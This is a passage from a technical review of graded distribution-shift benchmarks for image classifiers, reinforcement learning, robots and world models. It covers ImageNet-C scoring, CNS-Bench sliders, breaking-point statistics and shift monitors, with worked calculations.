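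The cumulative series has advantages despite its dependence on order. It needs only four shifted environments, and the resulting curve is easy to read. It also tests whether small changes add up to failure, which single-factor shifts can't do. A detector that loses 0.05 to each of four changes alone might look safe in every single-factor test and still lose 0.40 when all four occur together. In some applications, the changes also have a natural order. If a factory will replace its lamps this year and its cameras next year, its engineers need to know the drop caused by the new cameras once the new lamps are in place.

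A tester can measure the effect of each factor alone by adding three environments, which shift only texture, only lightness and only position, since e1 already shifts only hue. The net interaction is then the difference between the total drop in e4 and the sum of the four single-factor drops. Alternatively, the tester can run the series in reverse order, starting with position. This gives two drops for each factor, and their average is the factor's Shapley value if no more than two factors interact at a time.

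### Combined shifts across eight datasets

The comparison of single and combined shifts by Jeon and colleagues is the broadest evidence on how shifts combine, though its design differs from a cumulative series. They kept the test set balanced and built the shifts into the training data. Using dSprites, a set of simple coloured shapes, they illustrate three kinds:

- **Spurious correlation:** nearly all the training squares are red, the ellipses yellow and the hearts blue.
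- **Low data drift:** red shapes are rare in training but common in the test.
- **Unseen data shift:** training contains no blue shapes at all.

A combined shift applies different kinds of shift to different attributes. The researchers applied combined shifts to dSprites, Shapes3D (rendered solids), SmallNORB (toys), CelebA (faces) and DeepFashion (clothes). Each of these five datasets has nine single shifts and 24 combined ones, which gives 165 pairs of training and test sets. Three collections with natural shifts (wildlife photographs, satellite images and the Camelyon17 tissue images) bring the total to 168. The researchers trained models with 26 methods.

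Performance generally fell as the number of shifts grew, but spurious correlation was the exception. It did more harm alone than the other two kinds of shift did together, and adding either of them to it made almost no further difference. A floor effect may explain part of this, because a dSprites classifier that relies only on colour is right on a third of a balanced test set, no better than guessing among the three shapes.

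The training sets were also small. On Shapes3D, models trained on 65 images under spurious correlation and 624 under low data drift, so the scores can't be compared directly. The researchers therefore compared the kinds of shift mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where they could keep the sizes nearly equal. Only 1% of the images broke the spurious correlation, which on dSprites meant about 11 of 1,091. The *DiagViB-6* networks had about 2,190 such images when they stopped relying on their shortcuts, which may be why models had so much more trouble with the correlation here.

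The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of an ordinary ResNet-18 and five families of remedies. "Controlled" refers to the five datasets with built-in shifts, and the averages include both single and combined shifts.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Natural shifts, from scratch | Natural shifts, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
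| Data augmentation | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| Improving the worst-served groups | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |
| Generalising from a single domain | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| Learning stable features | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |

Pre-training on ImageNet helped most, raising every average in the table. On the controlled datasets, augmentation was the best family of methods, and the only specialised family whose average the pre-trained ResNet-18 did not beat. A method that helped against one kind of shift there usually helped against the others. On the natural shifts, all four augmentation methods did worse than the ordinary ResNet-18 when neither was pre-trained. Jeon and colleagues write that augmentation significantly improves robustness on these shifts too, but their figures support this only for pre-trained networks.

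Jeon and colleagues also tested general-purpose models from 2021 to 2024, such as CLIP and GPT-4o, without training them on the task. With the best prompt for each model, they averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets and 32.2% on the natural ones. Scores depended heavily on the prompt's wording. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, ranged from 49% to 86% on dSprites.

### Single and compound shifts in RobustRLlib

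*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures single and compound shifts on separate grids in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a control policy from rewards. Its standard tasks are simulations such as walking robots, mazes and car racing. Scores run from roughly 0 for a random policy to 100 for a strong reference policy, but can fall outside that range.

The largest grid has 220 shifted conditions, each changing one factor, such as gravity or motor strength, at one of four levels of severity. It was used to test 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness. Those 14 scored on average 10.3 points higher than the six standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. A second grid has 44 conditions, all on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and varies the type of disturbance, such as random sensor noise or noise chosen to mislead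 the policy. On this grid, methods did not reliably do best on the kind of shift they were designed for. For example, ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against distorted observations, also led when the disturbance affected the robot's actions.

Neither grid combined several kinds of disturbance, so Chen and colleagues built a compound test for Hopper and another for Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal. They took most of the settings from two earlier projects on moving policies from simulation to real robots. The Hopper test combines altered friction, mass and motor strength with occasional shoves, noisy motor commands and delayed actions. The Pusher test combines altered physics, noisy sensors, irregular control timing and a displaced goal.

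The two strongest robust algorithms, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL (which learns from recorded data), both fell below half of their normal scores when all the disturbances were combined, a larger drop than any single source caused. Among the single sources, altered physics lowered scores the most in both tasks, Hopper and Pusher. Next came delay for Hopper, which reduced the score by about two thirds, and the displaced goal for Pusher, which reduced it by a quarter.

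In Hopper, delay alone lowers the score by about two thirds, and altered physics lowers it by more. These losses can't simply add up, because their sum would exceed the whole score. The interaction is probably negative, since a robot that has already fallen because of the delay loses little more when its mass is also wrong.

The ranking of the sources also depends on which factors each one includes and how widely they vary. For Pusher, "physics" combines four factors with wide ranges. The mass of the arm's parts varies from 0.03 to 32 times normal, and the damping of its joints from 0.02 to 1,800 times. The sensor noise, by contrast, is only an eighth of each reading's usual variation. Physics might not rank first if the ranges were more similar.

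Leaving out one source of disturbance at a time would separate the sources' effects better, by showing how much each one reduces performance when the others are present. Hopper has three sources, so this would take three more conditions. Together with the single-source and combined tests, they would complete all eight combinations, enough to calculate every interaction and the Shapley values.

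## Choosing the size of a change and locating the breaking point

A comparison between factors depends on how large each change is. In the Pusher simulation, altered physics may have ranked as the most harmful disturbance only because its factors varied so widely. Similarly, in an image benchmark, a tester who shifts the hue by 10° and moves the digit by 40 pixels will probably conclude that position matters more than hue, but would probably conclude the opposite after a 120° hue shift and a 2-pixel move.

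### Three meanings of "graded"

"Graded" can refer to the number of factors changed, as in the series from e0 to e4, or to severity, meaning how far one factor has moved, such as 30°, 60° and then 90° of hue. It can also refer to how little the test distribution overlaps the training distribution, which is how Friedman and Chowers define the intensity of a shift.

These scales can rank environments differently. An environment with four barely visible changes comes at the end of a cumulative series, but a single change from red to blue may hurt a model's performance more.

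Overlap also behaves differently from severity, because some test images still fall within the training range. Suppose a network trains on hues from 0° to 30° and is tested on hues spread evenly from 0° to 40°. A quarter of the test images lie outside the training range, so the intensity is 0.25. Widening the test range to 60° raises the intensity to 0.5, and widening it to 120° raises it to 0.75. If the network's accuracy is 0.90 on hues inside the training range and 0.50 on hues outside it, its overall accuracy at these three intensities is 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Accuracy falls steadily even though distant hues are no harder for the network than near ones. Scoring the images outside the training range separately would show that accuracy on them stays at 0.50.

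### Comparing a turn of hue with a shift in position

A 30° change in hue and a 30-pixel shift in position have no common unit. The simplest option is to report the generator's own settings, which anyone can reproduce. A benchmark's designer can also express each change as a share of the available range. Hue can move at most 180° from its starting point, so 30° is a sixth of the range. If a digit's centre can lie anywhere from 1/7 to 6/7 of the way across a 128-pixel canvas, it can move about 91 pixels, so 30 pixels is about a third. But these shares depend on arbitrary choices in the generator's design. On a canvas twice as wide, the same 30 pixels would be only about a sixth of the range.

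The builder can also choose levels that reduce a reference model's accuracy by the same amount. If the reference network loses 0.10 of its accuracy at a 40° hue rotation and also at a 25-pixel shift, both become level 1. The test is then partly circular, because the reference network is equally sensitive to hue and position at level 1 by construction. Testing it there can't show which matters more, and networks with similar training will probably look balanced too. If the reference network tolerates changes of position unusually well, level 1 will be a large displacement, and other networks will look fragile by comparison.

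*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses a reference network to rescale the errors instead of the severities. Its test set, ImageNet-C, is now dated, but later benchmarks still use its measures. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs. Each corruption has five severity levels, which gives 75 altered versions of each photograph. Some corruptions also vary within a level. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud. Researchers should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four others for development.

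For each corruption c, they add up a network's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions of the model's error divided by a baseline model's error. The division adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does.

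Any baseline gives a usable score, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any will do, even one that is always wrong, but the choice can change how networks rank. For example, if network P misclassifies 40% of foggy images and 20% of brightened ones, and network Q misclassifies 30% and 28%, Q has the lower average error, 29% against 30%. Dividing by the error rates of a baseline that misclassifies 80% of the foggy images and 40% of the brightened ones gives P a score of 0.50 on both and Q scores of 0.375 and 0.70, an average of 0.54, so P ranks ahead of Q. The division gives an error on a brightened image twice the weight of an error on a foggy one, because the baseline's error rate is half as high on brightened images.

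A second measure, the relative mCE, replaces each error rate with its rise above the network's error on clean images. The table gives some of the 2019 results, in per cent:

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

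ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. However, this comparison favors AlexNet, which already misclassifies 43.5% of clean images and so has less accuracy to lose.

The same severity level can be harder for a model under one type of corruption than another. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representations of images, tests CLIP on ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, but shot noise, which imitates the randomness of light, did so only from severity 4. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have processed ImageNet-C slightly differently, so it specifies whose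 AlexNet figures it divides its own by.

### Feature distances and human judgement

A builder can avoid using a model's errors by measuring how far a change moves the images in a network's feature space, the lists of numbers by which the network represents them. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, did this with a vision transformer. They compared ordinary ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-C and two other sets. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs that researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. The table gives cosine distances, which are 0 when two feature vectors point in the same direction:

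| Compared with ImageNet | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.0041 | 0.0151 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.0366 | 0.3440 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 0.0710 | 0.2153 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 2 | 0.0651 | 0.2286 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 0.0670 | 0.2553 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 4 | 0.0694 | 0.2999 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 0.0735 | 0.3829 |

The order of the datasets by distance from ImageNet depends on the layer. At the last layer, the distance grows with every severity level of ImageNet-C, but at the middle layer, severity 1 is farther from ImageNet than severities 2, 3 and 4. Although Gabetni and colleagues describe the distance as increasing with severity, at the middle layer this is true only when comparing the first level with the last. ImageNet-R is closer to ImageNet than every level of ImageNet-C at the middle layer, but farther than severity 4 at the last layer.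 Anyone who calibrates a benchmark this way should therefore report the network and layer, and ideally check that a second network gives the same order.

Human error rates can't measure the size of many covariate shifts because the label must stay readable. People read a blue 7 as easily as a red one, so their error rate stays near zero whether the hue turns by 30° or 120°. Human errors are more useful for setting an upper limit. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. To order the milder levels, a benchmark builder can ask people how visible each change is, but a change that people barely see may still be large for a network.

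### Moving the test images away from the training images

Friedman and Chowers tried to control overlap directly. Their generator always turns the same vector into the same image, so they could decide which vectors supply the training images and which supply the test images. They made small photographs resembling those in CIFAR10, a ten-class collection, and others resembling ten classes of ImageNet, in three designs:

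- **Overlap:** the test half of the vector space, here half of a sphere, rotates away from the training half, as described earlier.
- **Extend:** the test region keeps growing beyond the edge of the training half.
- **Truncation:** the training vectors are short, and the test vectors get longer.

All the classifiers lost accuracy in every design, and truncation lowered it the most. For the ImageNet-like pictures, the researchers usually left out the longest vectors because the generator produced strong artefacts at those lengths.

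They then plotted each loss of accuracy against the average distance from a test image to its nearest training image. The points lay roughly on a straight line, and they used its slope to measure robustness. A slope of 0 means no loss, and a steeper decline means less robustness. Randomly altering the training images made the slope gentler for every classifier in that comparison, but accuracy still fell by around 10%.

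In the overlap design, a small ResNet lost about as much accuracy when trained on twice as many images of the same kind. It lost none when trained on images from the whole vector space. The researchers conclude that the range of the training data matters more than its size, which fits the *DiagViB-6* results. However, the test included no regions unfamiliar to the full-range network, so its flat accuracy curve shows good coverage but is little evidence of how it would handle a new kind of image.

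The ResNet also lost less than a vision transformer, an MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions) and a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Friedman and Chowers attribute this to the assumptions about images built into convolution. Their training sets were only as large as CIFAR10's, so the ranking may not apply to transformers trained on much more data.

A straight line could arise because the test set contains a growing share of unfamiliar images, as in the hue example above, since the average distance to the nearest training image would grow with that share. The recipe in the paper's appendix makes this explanation unlikely for the overlap design. Each vector is the halfway point between a random vector and a fixed target, and the researchers rotate the target. The CIFAR10-like images have vectors with 3,072 dimensions, where almost every random vector is nearly perpendicular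 to the target, so nearly all the halfway points lie in a thin band about 45° from it. Rotating the target by 10° moves the band by almost ten times its standard deviation, so the training and test vectors hardly overlap.

Accuracy therefore declines beyond such small angles because the images become increasingly distant. But this also means the angle is a poor measure of overlap. Two half-spheres 10° apart share 94% of their area, while the vectors the recipe produces barely overlap.

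### Sliders for snow, fog and painting

ImageNet-C includes snow at five severity levels, but a simple algorithm adds it to existing photographs, so it doesn't look very realistic. A diffusion model can produce more realistic snow because it generates the whole image from random noise in many steps, guided by a text prompt. But the prompt "a fox in heavy snow" gives no control over the amount of snow, and the fox's pose may also change.

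Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, solve this with sliders. They train a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, that pushes the diffusion model from "fox" towards "fox in heavy snow". They then add these weights to the model's own in adjustable strength:

θ* = θ + s × θ_LoRA

Here θ stands for the original weights and s for the scale. At s = 0 the picture has no added snow, and raising s adds snow. The researchers start every picture in a series from the same random noise, so the same fox appears at every scale. They also switch the adapter off for the first quarter of the steps, when the model sets the picture's overall structure.

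The benchmark uses a separate adapter for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, 1,400 in all. Training them took about 2,000 GPU hours. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are weather conditions, such as snow, fog and sandstorm. The published scales run from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5.

Raising the slider's scale makes a shift such as snow more visible on average, but equal steps do not produce equal changes. When the researchers raised the scale by 0.5, CLIP's measure of the shift increased in only 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of the images at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5, so the last step added much less than the two before it.

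A strong adapter can destroy the object along with the background. In a labelled sample of snow and cartoon pictures, 2,966 pictures showed the right class at scale 0, but only 2,110 of their counterparts did at scale 2.5. Without a filter to remove pictures that no longer show the right class, the benchmark would count the generator's mistakes as classifier errors.

The filter makes four checks. Two use CLIP to compare the picture with a text, which names only the class in one check and both the class and the shift in the other. The other two compare the picture with its unshifted version, using features from CLIP and from DINOv2. If a picture fails two checks, the filter discards it. On the labelled sample, this removed 88% of the invalid pictures and 12% of the valid ones. An earlier method that uses only CLIP's comparison with text removed 90% of the invalid pictures, but also 36% of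 the valid ones. Many of those valid pictures were hard to classify, so removing them made a classifier look more robust than it was.

Dünkel and colleagues then kept only the series whose pictures were valid at every scale. This cut the set from 420,000 pictures to 192,168, or 32,028 at each of six scales. In a random sample of 300 pictures, people found three that no longer showed the class. The procedure favours pictures that still show their class under a strong adapter, so the benchmark may understate how much harm the same shifts do in general.

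The researchers kept networks trained on ImageNet out of the filter because they were testing those networks. But they also tested classifiers based on CLIP and DINOv2, and the filter tends to keep pictures in which these two models still recognise the object. This could inflate those classifiers' scores.

**How the rankings change**

The study covers more than 40 classifiers, and the table shows the accuracy of five, averaged over the 14 shifts. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and DeiT3 is a vision transformer with a modern training recipe.

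| Classifier | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| ConvNeXt, base size | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| DeiT3, base size | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| CLIP, base size | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2, large size | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

CLIP has the lowest accuracy of the five at scale 0 and the second highest at scale 2.5. It averages 0.86 over all six scales and ConvNeXt averages 0.89, although CLIP is ahead at the two strongest scales. Some of CLIP's advantage there could come from the filter.

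The ranking of models by loss of accuracy can also change with the scale of the shift. Under the painting style, an ordinary vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures at a low scale but more at high scales, while under the cartoon style the ranking stayed the same throughout. Dünkel and colleagues saw similar reversals when they applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven levels, so the effect isn't limited to images made with diffusion models. They recommend reporting accuracy at several scales, not only as an average.

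They also caution that the intended shift may not always be the cause of a failure, because the generator has its own biases. When generating a dog in a sandstorm, it may also change the background or the breed.

### Locating the breaking point

The breaking point is the first environment or severity at which a model's score falls below a threshold fixed in advance. Consider two models on a task with ten equally common classes, where guessing scores 0.10:

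| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

These two models have the same average. They also get identical scores on the measures from ImageNet-C, whatever the baseline, because they have the same clean error and their error rates over levels 1 to 4 both add up to 1.25.

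A natural threshold is halfway between the starting score and chance. Here the threshold is 0.50. Model A scores 0.62 at level 3 and 0.40 at level 4. If accuracy falls in a straight line between them, A crosses the threshold (0.62 − 0.50)/(0.62 − 0.40) = 0.55 of the way from level 3 to level 4, so near level 3.5. Model B stays above the threshold throughout the tested range but might fall below it at a larger shift, so a report should give B's breaking point as "beyond level 4".

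With a threshold of 0.80, the order reverses, with B breaking at level 1 and A at level 3. Someone who sees the results first can therefore choose a threshold that favours either model. The threshold should come from the application. For a sorting machine, it could be the lowest accuracy at which the machine still saves more work than it causes. A is the better choice if conditions will stay within level 2, and B is better if they may reach level 4.

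*CNS-Bench* uses a related term, "failure point", for the lowest scale at which a classifier gets a given image wrong. Failure points are spread over the scales under the snow shift, but most lie around 1.5 under the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that a classifier may start to answer "comic book", which is also an ImageNet class. If so, some of these failures are debatable, because a cartoon of a fox could reasonably carry either label.

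A classifier can fail on an image at one scale and recognise it again at the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured this instability with ImageNet-P, a companion test of image sequences in which each frame differs only slightly from the one before. When the frames changed in scale, a ResNet-18 changed its answer between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. The share of images that have failed at least once by a given level can therefore be higher than the error rate at that level, so the two are not interchangeable.

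### Sampling error in the breaking point

With 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 0.62 has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000), or about 0.015, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.65. The steeper the curve, the less this error shifts the breaking point. Model A loses 0.22 between levels 3 and 4, so sampling error shifts its crossing by only about 0.05 of a level. The assumption that accuracy falls in a straight line between those levels matters more. The true crossing could lie anywhere between them, so testing at level 3.5 would help more than adding images.

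The crossing is harder to locate on a flat curve. Model B loses only 0.03 between levels 3 and 4. If the threshold were 0.635, halfway between its two scores, the standard error of the crossing would be about a third of a level, and a new sample of images could easily put the crossing below level 3 or above level 4.

Using the same base images at every level makes small drops in accuracy much easier to measure. With a fresh set of 1,000 images at each level, B's drop of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.022, so it could well be noise. Suppose instead that both levels use the same 1,000 images, and that B newly fails on 50 of them and newly succeeds on 20 when going from level 3 to level 4. The drop is still 0.03, but its standard error is √(70 − 30²/1,000)/1,000, or about 0.008, because images that B gets right at both levels or wrong at both no longer add noise. Random elements of the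 generator, such as the texture crop, should also stay fixed across levels. Sharing images does not make the accuracy at any single level more precise, because all levels still depend on the same sample.

Testing many levels can make a model appear to break too early. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.51 at five successive levels and the threshold is 0.50. With a separate set of 1,000 images at each level, each measured score has a 26% chance of falling below the threshold, so the chance that at least one does is 78%. Using the same images at every level reduces this problem, because the errors then tend to go in the same direction. A tester can also fit a smooth declining curve to all the scores, or count a break only when the scores at two successive levels fall below the threshold. The tester has to choose the rule and the threshold before the test.

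### Small shifts that a monitor can miss

Images that arrive in use have no severity labels, so a team may instead run a monitor, a program that checks whether new inputs still resemble the training data. Gabetni and colleagues tested existing detectors on ImageNet-V2, the set closest to ImageNet in their feature comparison. None of the detectors had seen labelled examples of the shift. Fourteen that use a trained classifier's outputs or features distinguished the new photographs from the old with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.59. Twelve anomaly detectors scored from 0.50 to 0.55, and three methods based on generative models scored 0.62 or 0.63. On ImageNet-R, the best detector scored 0.87.

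A model could therefore lose accuracy before such a monitor reacts. This is an inference, because the study measures detection, not a classifier's loss of accuracy on the same images. *CNS-Bench* supports it indirectly. At scale 1.5, ResNet-50 has lost 0.06 of its accuracy, while people can clearly identify the shift in only half the images.

The AUROCs describe decisions about single images, and a monitor that pools many images can detect a shift much more reliably. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.59 means that the average score moves by about 0.3 standard deviations. Over 100 new images, the standard error of the average is 0.1 standard deviations, so the move is about three standard errors. If only one image in twenty comes from the new conditions, the average moves by only about 0.015 standard deviations, and the monitor needs about 40,000 images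 to detect the move with the same confidence.

Gabetni and colleagues propose a method that learns from a pool of unlabelled images. Starting from images known to be ordinary, it provisionally labels the most similar images in the pool as ordinary and the least similar as shifted, then extends both labels step by step to neighbouring images. When half the pool was shifted, its AUROC averaged 0.98 on ImageNet-V2 and GenImage, a set of AI-generated pictures of ImageNet's classes. When only 5% was shifted, the average over all four of their ImageNet test sets fell from 0.98 to 0.92, still far above the other detectors' scores on small shifts. But the method needs a pool that already contains shifted images, so a deployed classifier may process many of them before the monitor can learn to recognise them.

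Learning from artificial corruptions also doesn't prepare this method well for subtler changes. It scored only 0.63 on ImageNet-V2 after learning from ImageNet-C, against 0.90 after learning from GenImage. A team that relies on a monitor should therefore run it alongside the model at every level of the graded test. If the model breaks at level 2 and the monitor first raises an alarm at level 4, the model can fail unnoticed at levels 2 and 3.

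## Graded shifts for robots, world models and driving

A robot's actions change what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's answers don't affect the next image it receives. If a new camera angle makes a robot misjudge the position of a cup by two centimetres, its gripper may knock the cup over. The robot then faces a fallen cup, which the tester didn't plan and which may not appear in the robot's training data.

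Robot benchmarks usually count success per episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, so small losses at each stage of the task compound. If a robot gets through each of three stages 90% of the time, it completes 0.9³, or 73%, of episodes. A shift that lowers the success rate at each stage to 80% reduces this to 51%. Running an episode also takes far longer than classifying an image, so a robot test may have 20 episodes per task where an image test has thousands of images.

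A shift can make a task physically impossible, in which case failure is not evidence about the robot's robustness. To prevent this, *VABAR* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of industrial jobs such as sorting tools and routing cables, keeps every object within the robot's reach and allows only physically valid starting scenes. In a gear assembly task, for example, the scene can be made by removing some gears from a correctly assembled set, which guarantees that a solution exists.

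Moving a digit within an image doesn't change its label, but a robot has to move differently if its bowl is 10 cm further left. Robot benchmarks therefore keep the goal and the test for success fixed and let the correct movements vary. Recolouring the bowl is still an ordinary covariate shift because the same movements remain correct, but making it more slippery is not, because the robot may then need a firmer grip for the same camera image.

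Most of the recent tests evaluate vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Others evaluate world models, which predict the result of an action so that a planner can compare possible actions before taking one.

### Light, camera, base position and blur in a simulated kitchen

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the vision-language-action policy GR00T N1.5 in simulated kitchens, changing one factor at a time. They began with 16 tasks and kept the four that the policy completed in at least 12 of 20 unshifted episodes: putting a pan and a sponge in the sink and running the water, rinsing the sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet, and washing lettuce. This threshold guards against the floor effect. It also ruled out two other policies, which succeeded once and twice in 40 unshifted episodes, so the results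 cover only GR00T N1.5.

The researchers fixed three levels for each factor before running any policy, which avoids the circularity of setting levels by a reference model's losses. They rendered 156 starting scenes, covering every task and condition, and checked that each scene was valid and that only the intended factor had changed. But they note that a valid starting scene doesn't guarantee that the robot can still complete the task. In three of the four tasks the robot isn't meant to drive around, so a base that starts 10 cm out of place could leave something out of reach.

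For the camera and the base, the program drew a random direction once per episode and used it at all three levels. If level 1 turned the camera left and slightly up, levels 2 and 3 turned it further the same way. If the program had drawn a new direction at each level, it might have picked a harmful one at level 2 and a harmless one at level 3.

Each condition had 80 episodes, 20 per task. The success rate without a shift was 0.738.

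| Factor | Settings at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 80, 60 and 40% of normal | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Camera angle | turned by up to 2°, 6° and 10° | 0.738 | 0.550 | 0.600 |
| Robot base | typically 2, 5 and 10 cm out of place, and turned by 2°, 5° and 10° | 0.663 | 0.588 | 0.475 |
| Gaussian blur | width 1, 2 and 4 | 0.550 | 0.225 | 0.000 |

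If the breaking point is set at half the starting score, blur reaches it at level 2, while the other three factors have not reached it by level 3. However, Wang and colleagues warn that the same level number can mean different amounts of change for different factors, so the table shows only that these blurs did more harm than these camera angles. Blur also affected all of the robot's cameras, while the camera shift did not affect the wrist view.

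The researchers conclude from the camera results that a larger shift does not always do more harm, because success rose from 0.550 at level 2 to 0.600 at level 3. That rise is only four episodes out of 80, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so it could easily be chance. On the pan task alone, the loss in success grew steadily, from 0 to 0.25 and then 0.35.

Every shifted episode had an unshifted twin with the same kitchen, starting state and random seed for the policy. Comparing the twins reveals changes that don't show up in the averages. At the first camera level, the success rate stayed the same, but four of the 80 episodes went from success to failure and four went from failure to success. With the light at 40%, ten successes became failures and eight failures became successes.

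Wang and colleagues interpret such swaps as sensitivity to the shift. The policy's randomness can't explain them, because the shared seed reproduces the same actions when nothing else changes. But an episode that depends on a borderline grasp might flip after even a trivial disturbance, since a tiny difference in the first movement alters everything the robot sees afterwards. Dimming the light by 1% and counting the flips would give a baseline for comparison.

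The swaps also make it harder to detect an effect with 80 episodes. At the lowest light level, the 95% confidence interval for the loss in success rate runs from −0.075 to 0.125. Dim light may therefore have no effect on this policy, or it may lower the policy's success rate by 10 percentage points.

**Failures by stage.** The simulator checks two or three milestones in each task, such as "pan in sink" and then "sponge in sink". The table covers only episodes that succeeded without the shift and failed with it. Each cell gives the number that failed before the first milestone, out of all such failures.

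| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 of 7 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Camera angle | 1 of 4 | 4 of 21 | 5 of 18 |
| Robot base | 2 of 14 | 6 of 19 | 8 of 24 |
| Gaussian blur | 8 of 22 | 26 of 44 | 59 of 59 |

Stronger blur made the policy fail earlier and more often. At level 3, it did not reach a first milestone in any of the 59 episodes it had completed with clear images. Having a person steer the robot using the same blurred images would show whether the images still contain enough detail for the task.

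The researchers also compare level 2 of the camera shift with level 1 of blur. Both lowered the success rate by 0.188, but four of the 21 camera failures (19%) came before the first milestone, compared with eight of the 22 blur failures (36%). These counts are too small to show that the two shifts make the policy fail at different stages.

### World models trained on a single rendering

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) trained world models for two tasks on one fixed appearance of each scene, then changed one factor at a time. In PushT, a disc pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface to a target position. In OGBench-Cube, a simulated robot arm moves a cube to a target.

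The planner needs an image of the goal. It generates 300 candidate sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict the result of each, and keeps the 30 whose results are closest to the goal. It then draws new candidates similar to those 30, and repeats this 30 times. The planner measures closeness in the model's internal representation, so a new colour can spoil the plan even though it has no effect on how the block moves.

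The study compared three kinds of representation:

- **DINO-WM** represents each patch of the image with features from DINOv2, which stay frozen while the world model trains.
- **SlotContrast-WM** groups similar features, from the newer DINOv3, into "slots", ideally one per object.
- **LeWM** learns a single vector for the whole image, using only the training data for the task.

In PushT, the researchers recoloured the disc, the block, the target and the background, added a distracting object, resized the disc or block to 0.5 or 1.5 times its original size, and replaced their shapes. SlotContrast-WM was the most robust to new object colours, while DINO-WM's performance fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour hurt all three models, especially LeWM, whose single vector encodes the background together with everything else.

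Every model failed on new shapes. A square block responds to a push differently from a T-shaped one, so the model has to predict motions that were not in its training data. Failing on a new shape is therefore a different weakness from failing on a red block, where only the appearance changes.

The cube task varied the colours of the cube, arm and floor, the cube's size, the camera angle (by 5°) and the brightness of the light. The two models with pretrained features stayed close to their normal success rates under all these changes. LeWM performed fairly well when the cube or arm changed, but a new floor colour or camera angle brought it close to random behaviour.

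Random behaviour succeeds in 48% of episodes here, which is unusually high, because the cube only has to end up within 4 cm of its target, wherever the arm is. SlotContrast-WM succeeds in about 73% without any shift, so its success rate can fall by only about 25 points before it is no better than random. In PushT, random behaviour succeeds in 2% of episodes and SlotContrast-WM in 85%, so the PushT results are much more informative.

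Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute most of the robustness to the pretrained features that the two better models share. This is plausible, but LeWM, which lacks pretraining, also differs from them by compressing the whole image into one vector. Testing a single-vector model built on frozen DINOv2 features would separate the two explanations. SlotContrast-WM's lead over DINO-WM could likewise come from either the slots or the newer DINOv3 features.

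### Shifts before and during an episode

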